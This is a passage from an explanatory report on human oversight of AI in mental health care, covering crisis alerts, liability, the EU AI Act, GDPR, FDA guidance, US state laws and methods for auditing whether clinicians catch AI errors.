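The report could also anchor the clinician to the AI's view. The clinician reads the person's risk level, and then the AI's guess at their main and secondary problems, before hearing anything from the person. Under the service's manual, nobody should assign a problem label until after a full clinician-led assessment, but a clinician can follow that rule and still spend the assessment confirming the AI's guess. Moving the guess to the end of the report would have no downside. NICE left the AI's prediction of problems out of its evaluation.

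NICE has allowed the use of two chatbots, Limbic Access and Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, for three years while the companies gather more evidence. It judged the risk low and the evidence limited, including the evidence on how the chatbots affect clinical decisions. Any time the chatbots save is meant to be used to improve assessments rather than shorten them.

Mircea and colleagues surveyed 131 clinicians, who reported feeling better and finding assessments easier when they had the chatbot's report. Some of the researchers are affiliated with Limbic, which sells the chatbot. The clinicians were comparing different patients from memory, and people who refer themselves online may be easier to assess than those a GP refers. The survey did not measure patients' outcomes or how quickly staff responded to crisis alerts. Sona's experience suggests that the share of people staff reach after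 a crisis alert would be one of the most useful figures for a local service to publish.

### School software and general chatbots

School monitoring rarely has Sona's difficulty, because a school can nearly always find the pupil. Products such as Gaggle scan what pupils write in their school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence. Gaggle's reviewers check the flagged material and pass whatever they consider serious to school staff, who decide what to do.

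A reviewer at the company can recognise a joke, a song lyric or an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. But the reviewer cannot ask the pupil anything, so a bleak poem may remain ambiguous however carefully they read it. Withholding a real warning is worse than passing on a harmless poem, so the reviewer has good reason to alert the school when unsure. School staff, who may have no clinical training, must then judge whether the pupil is at risk. A school that buys such software therefore needs a counsellor who is free to speak to the pupil, and a rule for what happens when an alert arrives at night.

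At the other extreme, general-purpose chatbots typically have no procedure for bringing in a human, according to Glasner and colleagues. If a user mentions suicide, the software alone determines the response, which is usually to encourage the person to seek help and give a crisis line's number.

OpenAI described two partial exceptions for ChatGPT in 2025. If its systems detected signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account was linked to a parent's, a small trained team would review the case and could alert the parent. Reviewers would also look at conversations in which someone seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer those cases to the police. The company said at the time that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

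The choice between these approaches predates ChatGPT. In *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems*, Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues (2019) contrast automatic alerts to carers, which can miss cases or raise false alarms, with asking users to refer themselves, which depends on their motivation. Giving someone a crisis line's number relies on self-referral, as did Sona's emails. The emails drew two acknowledgements from 56 people, which is not encouraging, although some of the others may have used the numbers without replying.

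Scale is a serious obstacle to doing more. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users a week and 1 in 1,000 of them triggers an alert. At ten minutes per alert, the company would need more than 400 full-time clinicians just to make the first calls. It could reserve clinicians for the most alarming conversations, but it would then have to set a threshold and accept responsibility for the people who fell below it.

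In a British Psychological Society survey of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, 88% raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight when clients use AI for support (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). The Centre for Mental Health has asked the British government to set safety standards for general-purpose AI and publish guidance on its risks. In November 2026, the UK's medicines regulator announced a scheme to explore how to evaluate safety measures in digital mental health products (MHRA, 2026, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*).

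### False alarms, notice and consent

The harm from a false alarm depends mostly on who responds to it, and how much it surprises the person flagged depends on what they knew beforehand.

| | Who decides what follows | What a false alarm can mean | What the person agreed to or knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanderbilt clinics | The treating clinician | Questions about suicide, a risk label on screen | Researchers did not ask for consent |
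| Sona | The clinician who takes the alert | A call from a stranger, at worst a police visit | A notice in the app before screening |
| REACH VET | The veteran's clinician | Hearing that one is at high risk of suicide | Scoring is automatic, and the clinician explains at contact |
| Talking Therapies | The service's clinical staff | A call about safety, extra questions | The person chooses the chatbot over other routes |
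| School software | Company reviewers, then the school | Questioning, a call to parents, at worst the police | Usually the school's terms for using its accounts |
| General chatbots | Mostly the software | An unwanted message about crisis services | The company's terms and policies |

At Vanderbilt, an ethics board let the researchers proceed without patients' consent. The researchers argued that asking for consent could prompt a conversation about suicide that the clinician would otherwise have decided against, which would spoil the comparison. That is a fair reason in a short trial whose main effect was a few extra questions. It would not justify never telling patients, since a clinic can tell all of them that software reads their records and may suggest questions for the clinician to ask.

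REACH VET's model runs every month on the records of everyone who has had VHA care in the past two years, without veterans signing up. Matthew Miller, who directs VA's suicide prevention work, told Government Executive that calls to flagged veterans are unscripted but begin with something like "you've been identified as being at elevated risk for suicide". David Shulkin, who launched the programme, recalls hearing of veterans who were amazed that someone had called at the worst time of their lives. Others might find such a call frightening or insulting. Clinicians could begin by asking how the veteran is and what would help, and explain the score afterwards.

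The Sona app showed users a notice before the questionnaire saying that a clinician would get in touch if their answers raised concerns, but several were still surprised to be contacted. In interviews with seven people whom clinicians had contacted, some remembered the notice but had not believed it. One wanted a separate page at sign-up saying "we might call you if we think it's necessary". Another had felt uneasy about giving emergency contacts' numbers to someone who phoned unexpectedly. Most of the seven were glad of the call, but people who ignored the clinicians' calls might have given a different account.

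A clearer warning could also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. Glasner and colleagues say some participants may have under-reported them or avoided the phone for this reason. But a warning could also make others more willing to answer an unknown number. If a tenth fewer people raised alerts (155 instead of 172) but the share reached rose from 42% to 50%, clinicians would speak to about 77 people instead of 73. That would still be a worse result if the 17 who stayed silent were the ones in most danger. A service could test this by randomly varying the wording and comparing how many people disclose suicidal thoughts, how many answer, and how serious their cases are.

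Police involvement is the hardest part of consent, because people may agree to a phone call without imagining officers at the door. The clinician first tried the emergency contact of the person with the acute result, then asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check. The service coordinated with local police, who met the person. The person denied any intention to die and did not go to hospital. The visit may have been unnecessary or well timed.

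Across both phases, 365 alerts led to one request for emergency help. If the software had been able to call the police by itself, many more people could have had police visits they did not need. Glasner and colleagues suggest that, where it is safe, clinicians should contact a person's existing therapist or doctor before turning to emergency services. To do that, a service has to ask for the therapist's or doctor's name and permission to call when the person signs up.

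## Assigning responsibility and meeting the law

Suppose a clinician at the invented clinic phones a woman whom the AI has flagged, talks to her for ten minutes and closes her case. She was depressed, and a month later she takes an overdose. The clinician made the decision and will probably get the blame. But if the managers had cut calls to ten minutes so that staff could get through the list, they could have prevented the mistake more reliably than the clinician could. Other errors divide up differently:

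| Error | Who decided | Who probably gets the blame | Who could best have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rushed call misses depression | The clinician | The clinician | The managers who set the length of calls |
| A depressed adult scores just below the threshold and gets no call | Nobody, as the output took effect by itself | Nobody, unless something terrible happens | The managers who set the threshold |
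| A software update makes every score too low | Nobody, for the same reason | The clinicians, for not noticing | The developer |

Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026), in *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Responsibility covers a person's duties and their part in causing the outcome. Accountability means having to explain and answer for those duties. Liability is the legal consequence, such as paying compensation. If nobody recorded who chose a bad threshold, a manager can be responsible for it without being accountable.

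### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. In these cases, blaming the operator protects the technology and its owners.

One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The plane's airspeed sensors iced up, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control within minutes. They made grave mistakes, and much of the commentary blamed them. But automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

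*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a later case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A more careful detective could have prevented this arrest, but only the chief and the companies could have prevented the next one, by not using such an inaccurate system.

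The term does not excuse every operator. A clinician who has an hour, the full record and the freedom to override the AI, but doesn't ask about suicide, is at fault regardless of the AI's output. A fair test is whether a competent person with the same time and information would usually have caught the error. Cigna's doctors, with 1.2 seconds for each claim, could not have. In Taib and colleagues' study, experienced readers typically missed most of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked, so blaming one reader for such a miss would do little to prevent more of them.

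### Following a wrong output, or rejecting a right one

Malpractice law compares a clinician with what a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would have done, according to *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*. A clinician who follows a wrong output is therefore not automatically negligent, and neither is one who rejects a right output. Others may be at fault as well:

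| | Clinician | Employer | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician follows a wrong output | At fault if a competent colleague would have seen that it did not fit the patient | At fault if it gave no training or time, or never tested the AI locally | Liable if the product was defective |
| Clinician rejects a right output | At fault if there was no reasonable basis for rejecting it | At fault if it ignored a flood of false alarms that taught staff to dismiss flags | Hard to hold liable, as the output was right |

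Madeira and colleagues describe three simpler ways to allocate liability and find each inadequate for psychiatry. The law could protect clinicians who reasonably rely on an approved system, but this would encourage them to defer to it. The law could also treat the AI as a mere tool and hold the clinician fully liable, but this would let developers and hospitals pass on risks they control. Or a common fund could compensate patients without proof of fault, which would help patients but give everyone else less reason to be careful. Their own proposal, which is not settled law, would divide liability according to who controlled each source of risk and could have prevented the harm.

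In the EU, the law is clearer about defective products than about careless use. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove one. Claims that a hospital used a sound product carelessly still depend on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a directive to make such claims easier to prove, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

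A family with good evidence of negligence may still lose. In England, for example, the family usually has to show that better care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose phoning people at risk of suicide prevents one death in ten. A family whose relative never got a call will struggle to meet that test, even though a clinic that fails to phone hundreds of such people will cause deaths. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a weak incentive to set the threshold well.

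It may affect individual clinicians much more. In an Italian survey of 254 psychiatrists that Madeira and colleagues cite, most reported practising defensively. A psychiatrist who does this might admit a patient mainly to avoid blame. A high score could add to the pressure, because it leaves a record that someone can later cite in court. The survey covered one country, relied on self-reports and did not ask about AI scores, so it can only suggest that this would happen.

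Madeira and colleagues propose a standard called "justified integration". Under this standard, a psychiatrist should know what the AI is for, check that the patient resembles the people it was developed on, compare the output with the rest of the clinical picture, and tell the patient about the AI when it matters to consent or trust. In high-stakes cases, the psychiatrist should also record reasons for following the output as well as for overriding it, so that agreeing does not become the easier choice.

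### What mock jurors think

Lawyers had worried that fear of being sued would make doctors avoid AI advice that departed from standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 US adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the US and Germany. The second study included German physicians as well as members of the public because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

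Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted the hospital's AI. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

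| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Agreed | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Agreed | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Disagreed | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. When the dose was non-standard, German physicians gave the AI's agreement particular weight, but it made no clear difference to German adults. The doctor who went against both the AI and standard care got the lowest rating in every group. But every average was above 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even that decision seemed more reasonable than not.

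These results suggest that liability gives doctors more reason to follow AI than to ignore it. That could strengthen automation bias, since an unsure doctor may find it safest to agree. However, the experiment used a single cancer case, and participants did not hear competing experts or deliberate as a jury would. The results also depended on the case having a standard dose. NICE advises staff in England not to use suicide risk prediction tools to decide who gets treatment. An English clinician who rejects a suicide score is therefore closer to the doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice, and might be judged leniently.

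The standard of care can also change. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi et al., 2026) discusses the point at which a validated AI becomes so established and accessible that a court could reasonably expect a clinician to consider it. After that, not consulting the AI could be negligent. Current suicide models miss so many cases that none seems close to that point.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

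The AI Act divides duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the organisation that uses the system, which it calls the deployer. Under Article 14, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

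*Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the developer and the authorities. The Act sets no minimum review time, and the duty to support reviewers is the closest it comes to prohibiting a deployer from giving a psychologist one minute per letter.

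Neither article generally requires a person to check each case. Article 14 does so only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The clinic could leave 9,300 adults without human review and still comply, as long as someone could monitor, override and stop the AI.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. A product such as a medical device is high-risk if EU law requires a third party to assess it before sale, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Most software for diagnosing depression would qualify this way. Other systems are high-risk because their use is listed in *Annex III*, which has no general entry for clinical screening. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of how to read the entries on public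 services and emergencies.

| Assessment | Position under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| Software that helps diagnose depression | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs third-party assessment |
| A chatbot that sorts contacts with an emergency mental health service by urgency | High-risk, as a listed use |
| A public body's AI that ranks people for scarce home-care hours | High-risk, as a listed use |
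| A public body's AI that finds people who may need preventive care | Outside the entry on public services, unless its output affects who gets the care |
| A law enforcement tool that predicts reoffending | Usually high-risk, as a listed use |
| A score for child-protection hotline staff | No entry names it |

The invented clinic has 350 hours for calls and uses the AI's scores to decide whom to call. If it screens people on behalf of a public authority, its use of the AI may well be listed, because it affects access to care. A private clinic that used the same AI for its own patients would not fall under that entry. The difference matters because Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed system helps make decisions about them, but not when a system is high-risk only as a medical device. Data protection law still requires a clinic to tell people how it uses their data.

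None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Listed systems on the market before the 2027 date are exempt unless the developer substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

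The extra time may help if hospitals use it to prepare. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from before the delay in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, is already in force. It gives people a right not to face a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can use health data in such a decision only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and in both cases it must have safeguards.

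In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had supplied a poor score to a bank, which then refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation of the score, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would be unable to.

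The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another for a contract, so its effect on a hospital that runs its own software is less certain. At the clinic, clinicians speak to the flagged adults and close many of their cases, so the score does not determine the outcome. Adults who are not flagged would have a stronger claim, since no person looks at their answers. European data protection regulators say that decisions affecting access to health services can be significant. A court might decide that not receiving a phone call is too minor to count, especially if the person can still see a doctor. But the clinic would be safer asking everyone for explicit consent before they fill in the questionnaire.

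The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act leaves "meaningful" largely undefined, although ministers can settle particular kinds of case by regulation. When judging whether human involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes predicting someone's health. The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use health data.

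Some regulators have treated frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that human involvement is not real. As Green points out, this pushes reviewers to disagree routinely. If an AI is right in 95% of cases, a good reviewer will agree with it nearly all the time, and a clinic that set a quota of overrides would mostly add errors. Better evidence of meaningful involvement would be reviewers who have information the AI lacks, enough time to use it, and a record of catching the AI's mistakes.

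### Whether a clinician can check the reasoning

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate based on whether human review is possible. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device and needs no FDA approval. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets that exemption.

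Software must meet four criteria to be exempt, according to the full text in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from medical information, and it must support a professional's judgement without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the output identify missing patient data.

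In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks depression treatments by comparing a patient's diagnosis and demographics with published studies. The clinician has time to check the ranking and can see which patient data the program used. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device, because it does not provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient.

Software for urgent decisions also doesn't qualify for the exemption, because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review it and are more prone to automation bias under pressure. A tool that predicts future heart problems may be exempt, but one that predicts them within 24 hours is not. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined "time-critical", so it is unclear whether a model that predicts suicide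 attempts within 30 days, like the one at Vanderbilt, could be exempt. Software that advises patients directly, as a mental health chatbot might, cannot use this exemption.

The test concerns what the developer intends the clinician to be able to do, so a hospital could buy software that passes and then give its clinicians only ten seconds for each recommendation.

### Illinois and other states

Illinois regulates the professional through its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), which covers services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. A licensed professional, such as a psychologist or social worker, may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions or communicate therapeutically with clients. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation.

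The Act also bars these professionals from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states", and this ban has no exception for human review. Read literally, it would stop a psychologist from using the invented clinic's AI, since estimating whether someone is depressed looks very much like detecting a mental state. But the Act's definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so the ban does not seem to apply to a psychiatrist who uses the same score. It is hard to see why the score would be safer when a psychiatrist uses it, especially if the psychologist is the one who speaks to the patient.

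Where the Act does permit AI, the professional must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". A therapist therefore cannot blame the software for a careless note, but must also answer for how a company handles data, which the therapist may have no way to inspect. Without matching duties on employers and developers, such a rule could create a moral crumple zone by law.

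Other states have taken different approaches. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows health practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient that they are using it. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, such as referring them to a crisis service. It does not require a clinician to step in.

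A 2025 review of all 50 US states, *Governing AI in Mental Health*, found that most had not clarified how malpractice law applies to AI in mental health. Legislators in New York and Rhode Island had proposed liability for certain harms even without negligence. A bill in Missouri would have placed responsibility on the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI", which could cover the hospital or the clinician but leaves out a developer who no longer owns the system.

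### Green's objection

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some emphasised people's freedom to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They follow wrong outputs, override right ones, and give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. The promise of human review then makes matters worse by reassuring the public about tools that an agency should not be using.

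Green illustrates this with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score that may only inform decisions a judge would have reached anyway is useless. If the score does change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

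The final AI Act, which lists what overseers must be able to do, is more specific than the 2021 proposal that Green criticised (*EU AI Act human oversight*). This addresses Green's complaint about vagueness better than the complaint about people's ability to oversee AI. The Act requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, but in Qazi and colleagues' trial, planted errors misled physicians even after 20 hours of training.

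A stronger reply is that people sometimes do the job well. Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's hotline staff did, and so did the social workers in the later Colorado trial. Both groups knew about a new allegation that the score did not reflect. Green's objection is much harder to answer when a reviewer only signs off on a summary of the same record that the AI used.

People may also want a human for reasons other than accuracy. Green accepts that individual justice can require human judgement. A patient can argue with a clinician, ask for an explanation and mention something the forms don't cover, but they can't do any of this with a reviewer they never meet.

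Green also opposes leaving decisions to algorithms. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that it improves decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A small clinic could not easily test an AI on thousands of patients or hold a public vote, and a long delay would harm patients if the AI turned out to help. The clinic could still publish the results of a smaller test and ask a patients' group to approve the plan. It should not tell patients that human review makes the AI safe unless it has evidence that its clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

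### Who does what at the clinic

The clinic can allocate duties by following the principle that Madeira and colleagues propose, which gives each duty to whoever controls the risk.

| Duty | Who has it | What they need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report the AI's accuracy and limits, and warn of updates | The developer | A contract that requires it |
| Set the threshold and the hours for calls | The managers, with advice from clinicians and patients | Local test results, and a written record of their reasons |
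| Override the AI in a particular case | The clinician | Enough time, the answers behind the score, and freedom to disagree |
| Stop the system | A named senior clinician | Authority to act at once, and a plan for working without the AI |
| Tell patients about the AI | The managers before screening, the clinician during the call | Plain wording and a number to ring |

The managers chose both the threshold and the number of hours, so they are responsible when adults who are depressed get no call. Clinicians are responsible for how they conduct the calls. If the managers later cut the calls from half an hour to ten minutes, they should record that decision too, because they would then share responsibility for the cases that clinicians wrongly close.

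Overrides should work in both directions. A clinician can close a flagged case, but should also be able to phone someone the AI did not flag, for example after a worried call from a relative. The clinic would need to reserve time for this. If it set aside 35 of its 350 hours, clinicians could make 70 such calls, but the 70 lowest-scoring people on the list would not be called. If one in five of those on the list who were not called were depressed, clinicians would have to find at least 14 depressed adults among the people they chose themselves for the change to be worthwhile.

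Any clinician should be able to ask for a halt, but one named person has to decide, or everyone may assume that somebody else will. That person should not need the managers' permission, since the managers may be reluctant to interrupt a service they have promised. If the clinic screens its 10,000 adults over a year, a week without the AI affects about 190 of them. Staff could phone those with the most worrying questionnaire answers until the developer fixes the problem. Without such a plan, the senior clinician might leave a faulty system running because the alternative seemed to be no screening.

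Before anyone fills in the questionnaire, the clinic should explain in writing that software helps decide who may get a call from a clinician, and whom to contact with questions or objections. The notice should say plainly that not getting a call does not mean that someone is well. The clinician can explain more during the call, but the adults who are not flagged will have only the notice, and 120 of them are depressed. If the clinic later discovers that it missed one of them, a manager should tell that person and explain how the threshold was set.

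## Auditing whether the human review works

A clinic can train its reviewers, let them override the AI and give them a stop button without learning whether they catch its mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists of such measures with empirical tests, which count how many bad outputs reviewers notice and correct. Cigna's doctors might have passed a checklist, since they had the authority to refuse to sign a denial. Tests are more informative but take time and expertise, and a service may have to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

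Langer and colleagues suggest running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. This could miss the worst cases, because a review that catches no errors can still pass the checklist. A service can save more money by collecting most of the evidence from its ordinary work.

### What to record

For each case, the service should record the reviewer's first judgement, the AI's output, the final decision, the time the reviewer took and the correct answer, if someone can establish it. It should also record the software version, so that an auditor can separate cases from before and after an update.

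Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, recommend recording clinicians' first and final decisions separately, to show which right answers they abandoned and which wrong ones they corrected. Li and Wang have not tested this procedure, but the reasoning is sound. If the file holds only a final decision that matches the AI's output, it doesn't show whether the reviewer deferred to the AI or reached the same view independently.

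The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it (*Human review*). For an audit, the clinic should log agreements in the same way, because a log of overrides alone leaves out every case in which a reviewer gave up a correct judgement to follow the AI.

The time a reviewer spends on a case is a weaker clue, because an obvious case may need only a few seconds. But if the typical record takes ten minutes to read and the typical decision takes 20 seconds, reviewers are not reading the records.

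### An audit of 1,000 cases

Suppose an auditor has all this information for 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the reviewers never changed an answer that the AI agreed with.

| Reviewer's first judgement and AI's output | Cases | Final decision right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 740 | 740 |
| Only the AI right | 140 | 98 |
| Only the reviewer right | 60 | 36 |
| Both wrong | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 874 |

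Two rates describe how well the reviewers used the AI:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right output / cases where only the AI was right = 98/140 = 70%

relative self-reliance = right judgements kept / cases where only the reviewer was right = 36/60 = 60%

Both rates leave out the 800 cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed from the start. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, such cases cannot show whether a person relied on the AI.

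The final accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 80% for the reviewers alone and 88% for the AI alone. The reviewers overrode the AI 78 times and were wrong in 42 of those cases and right in 36. If they had been right in more than half of their overrides, the final accuracy would have been higher than the AI's alone.

They did have some ability to tell good outputs from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 122 of the 200 disagreements, or 61%. If they had switched at random at that rate, they would have accepted about 61% of the right outputs and kept about 39% of their own right judgements. Their actual rates add up to 130%, compared with 100% for random switching.

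The override rate, 7.8%, reveals none of this. With the same 1,000 cases and the same 78 overrides, the final accuracy could have been anywhere from 80.2% to 92.2%:

| | Switched to a right output | Kept a right judgement | Override rate | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst possible | 62 of 140 | 0 of 60 | 7.8% | 80.2% |
| This audit | 98 of 140 | 36 of 60 | 7.8% | 87.4% |
| Best possible | 122 of 140 | 60 of 60 | 7.8% | 92.2% |

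Over-reliance, another common measure, can also mislead. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* found that 10 of 22 studies used a traditional definition, which counts every wrong final answer that matches a wrong output. By that definition, reviewers in this audit would have over-relied on 84 of the 120 wrong outputs, or 70%. But in 60 of those 84 cases, the reviewer had made the same mistake before seeing the output. The reviewer gave up a right judgement in only 24.

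A service needs both rates because a change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw example-based explanations switched to correct AI outputs more often than people who saw feature-based ones, but kept fewer of their own correct judgements than people who saw no explanation. A combined score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2 to 4 percentage points and made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but people corrected wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without (40%).

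If one kind of error does more harm, the auditor should calculate both rates separately for people with and without the condition. This requires a large audit. Even with 1,000 cases, the 60% rate for keeping correct judgements is calculated from only 60 of them, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 71%.

### Running the AI silently before launch

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the AI scores real patients as they arrive, but nobody involved in their care sees the output. This can uncover problems that did not appear during development.

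Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. In development data, the model had a 90% chance of ranking a kidney that needed surgery above one that did not. In the silent trial, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger and had more right-sided problems, but adjusting for these differences barely helped. The model failed mainly because the developers had trained it on JPEG files and the new images were PNG files. Converting the files raised the figure to 85%, and a retrained model reached 91% in a second silent trial.

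The suicide model at Vanderbilt also did worse in silent running than in development. Walsh and colleagues recorded 115,905 predictions over 296 days, and the same measure fell from 90% to 80%. The predicted probabilities were also poorly calibrated for the first five months. The researchers used those months to correct them, and calibration was better in the next five. The trial covered only inpatient, emergency and day-surgery visits, so it could not show how accurate the model would be in the neurology clinics where the hospital later tested alerts. The model appears to have overstated the risk in those clinics.

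Many silent trials leave out the most important check, which is comparing the AI's outputs with a clinical finding at the site. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer made this comparison. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, and Melissa McCradden, one of the researchers, wants them to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

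A silent trial cannot test the human review, because no reviewer sees the AI's output. But if clinicians record their judgements as usual, the trial can supply the "Cases" column of the audit table. The clinic would then know before launch how often only the AI is right and how often only the clinician is. It would also have the baseline it needs to detect a later loss of clinicians' skill.

### Planting errors

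If an AI makes too few errors to test its reviewers, an auditor can plant some, as researchers do. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

The Houston Forensic Science Center (HFSC), a crime laboratory in Texas, has done something similar since 2015. It mixes mock cases into its analysts' ordinary work. The analysts know about the programme but not which cases are tests. HFSC (2015) explains that people tend to be unusually careful when they know they are being tested, and that the aim is to challenge the whole system, not to catch people making mistakes. From 2015 to 2018, the laboratory submitted 973 blind samples. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests, so planted cases can be realistic.

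A mock sample in a laboratory is not a patient who needs help. In live care, the risk depends on how the auditor plants the error:

| Method | Risk to patients | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old cases with altered outputs, in a practice session | None | Reviewers know it is a test |
| An actor plays a flagged adult | Takes time from real patients | The actor may not be convincing |
| A wrong output for a real patient | The patient may get the wrong care | The correction may come too late |

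The last method is very hard to justify in mental health care, and nobody should plant a falsely reassuring score for a person who may be at risk of suicide. The software could reveal the true score before the decision takes effect, but that safeguard might fail, or the clinician might still be influenced by the false score.

The invented clinic could use actors, for example by having one describe grief without depression while the screen shows a high score. Twenty such calls would take ten hours, in which clinicians could have found about two more depressed adults. If clinicians reached the right decision in 12 of the 20 calls, their true rate could still be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The clinic would therefore have to get most of its data from practice sessions with old cases, and use a few actors to check whether clinicians behave differently when they don't know they are being tested.

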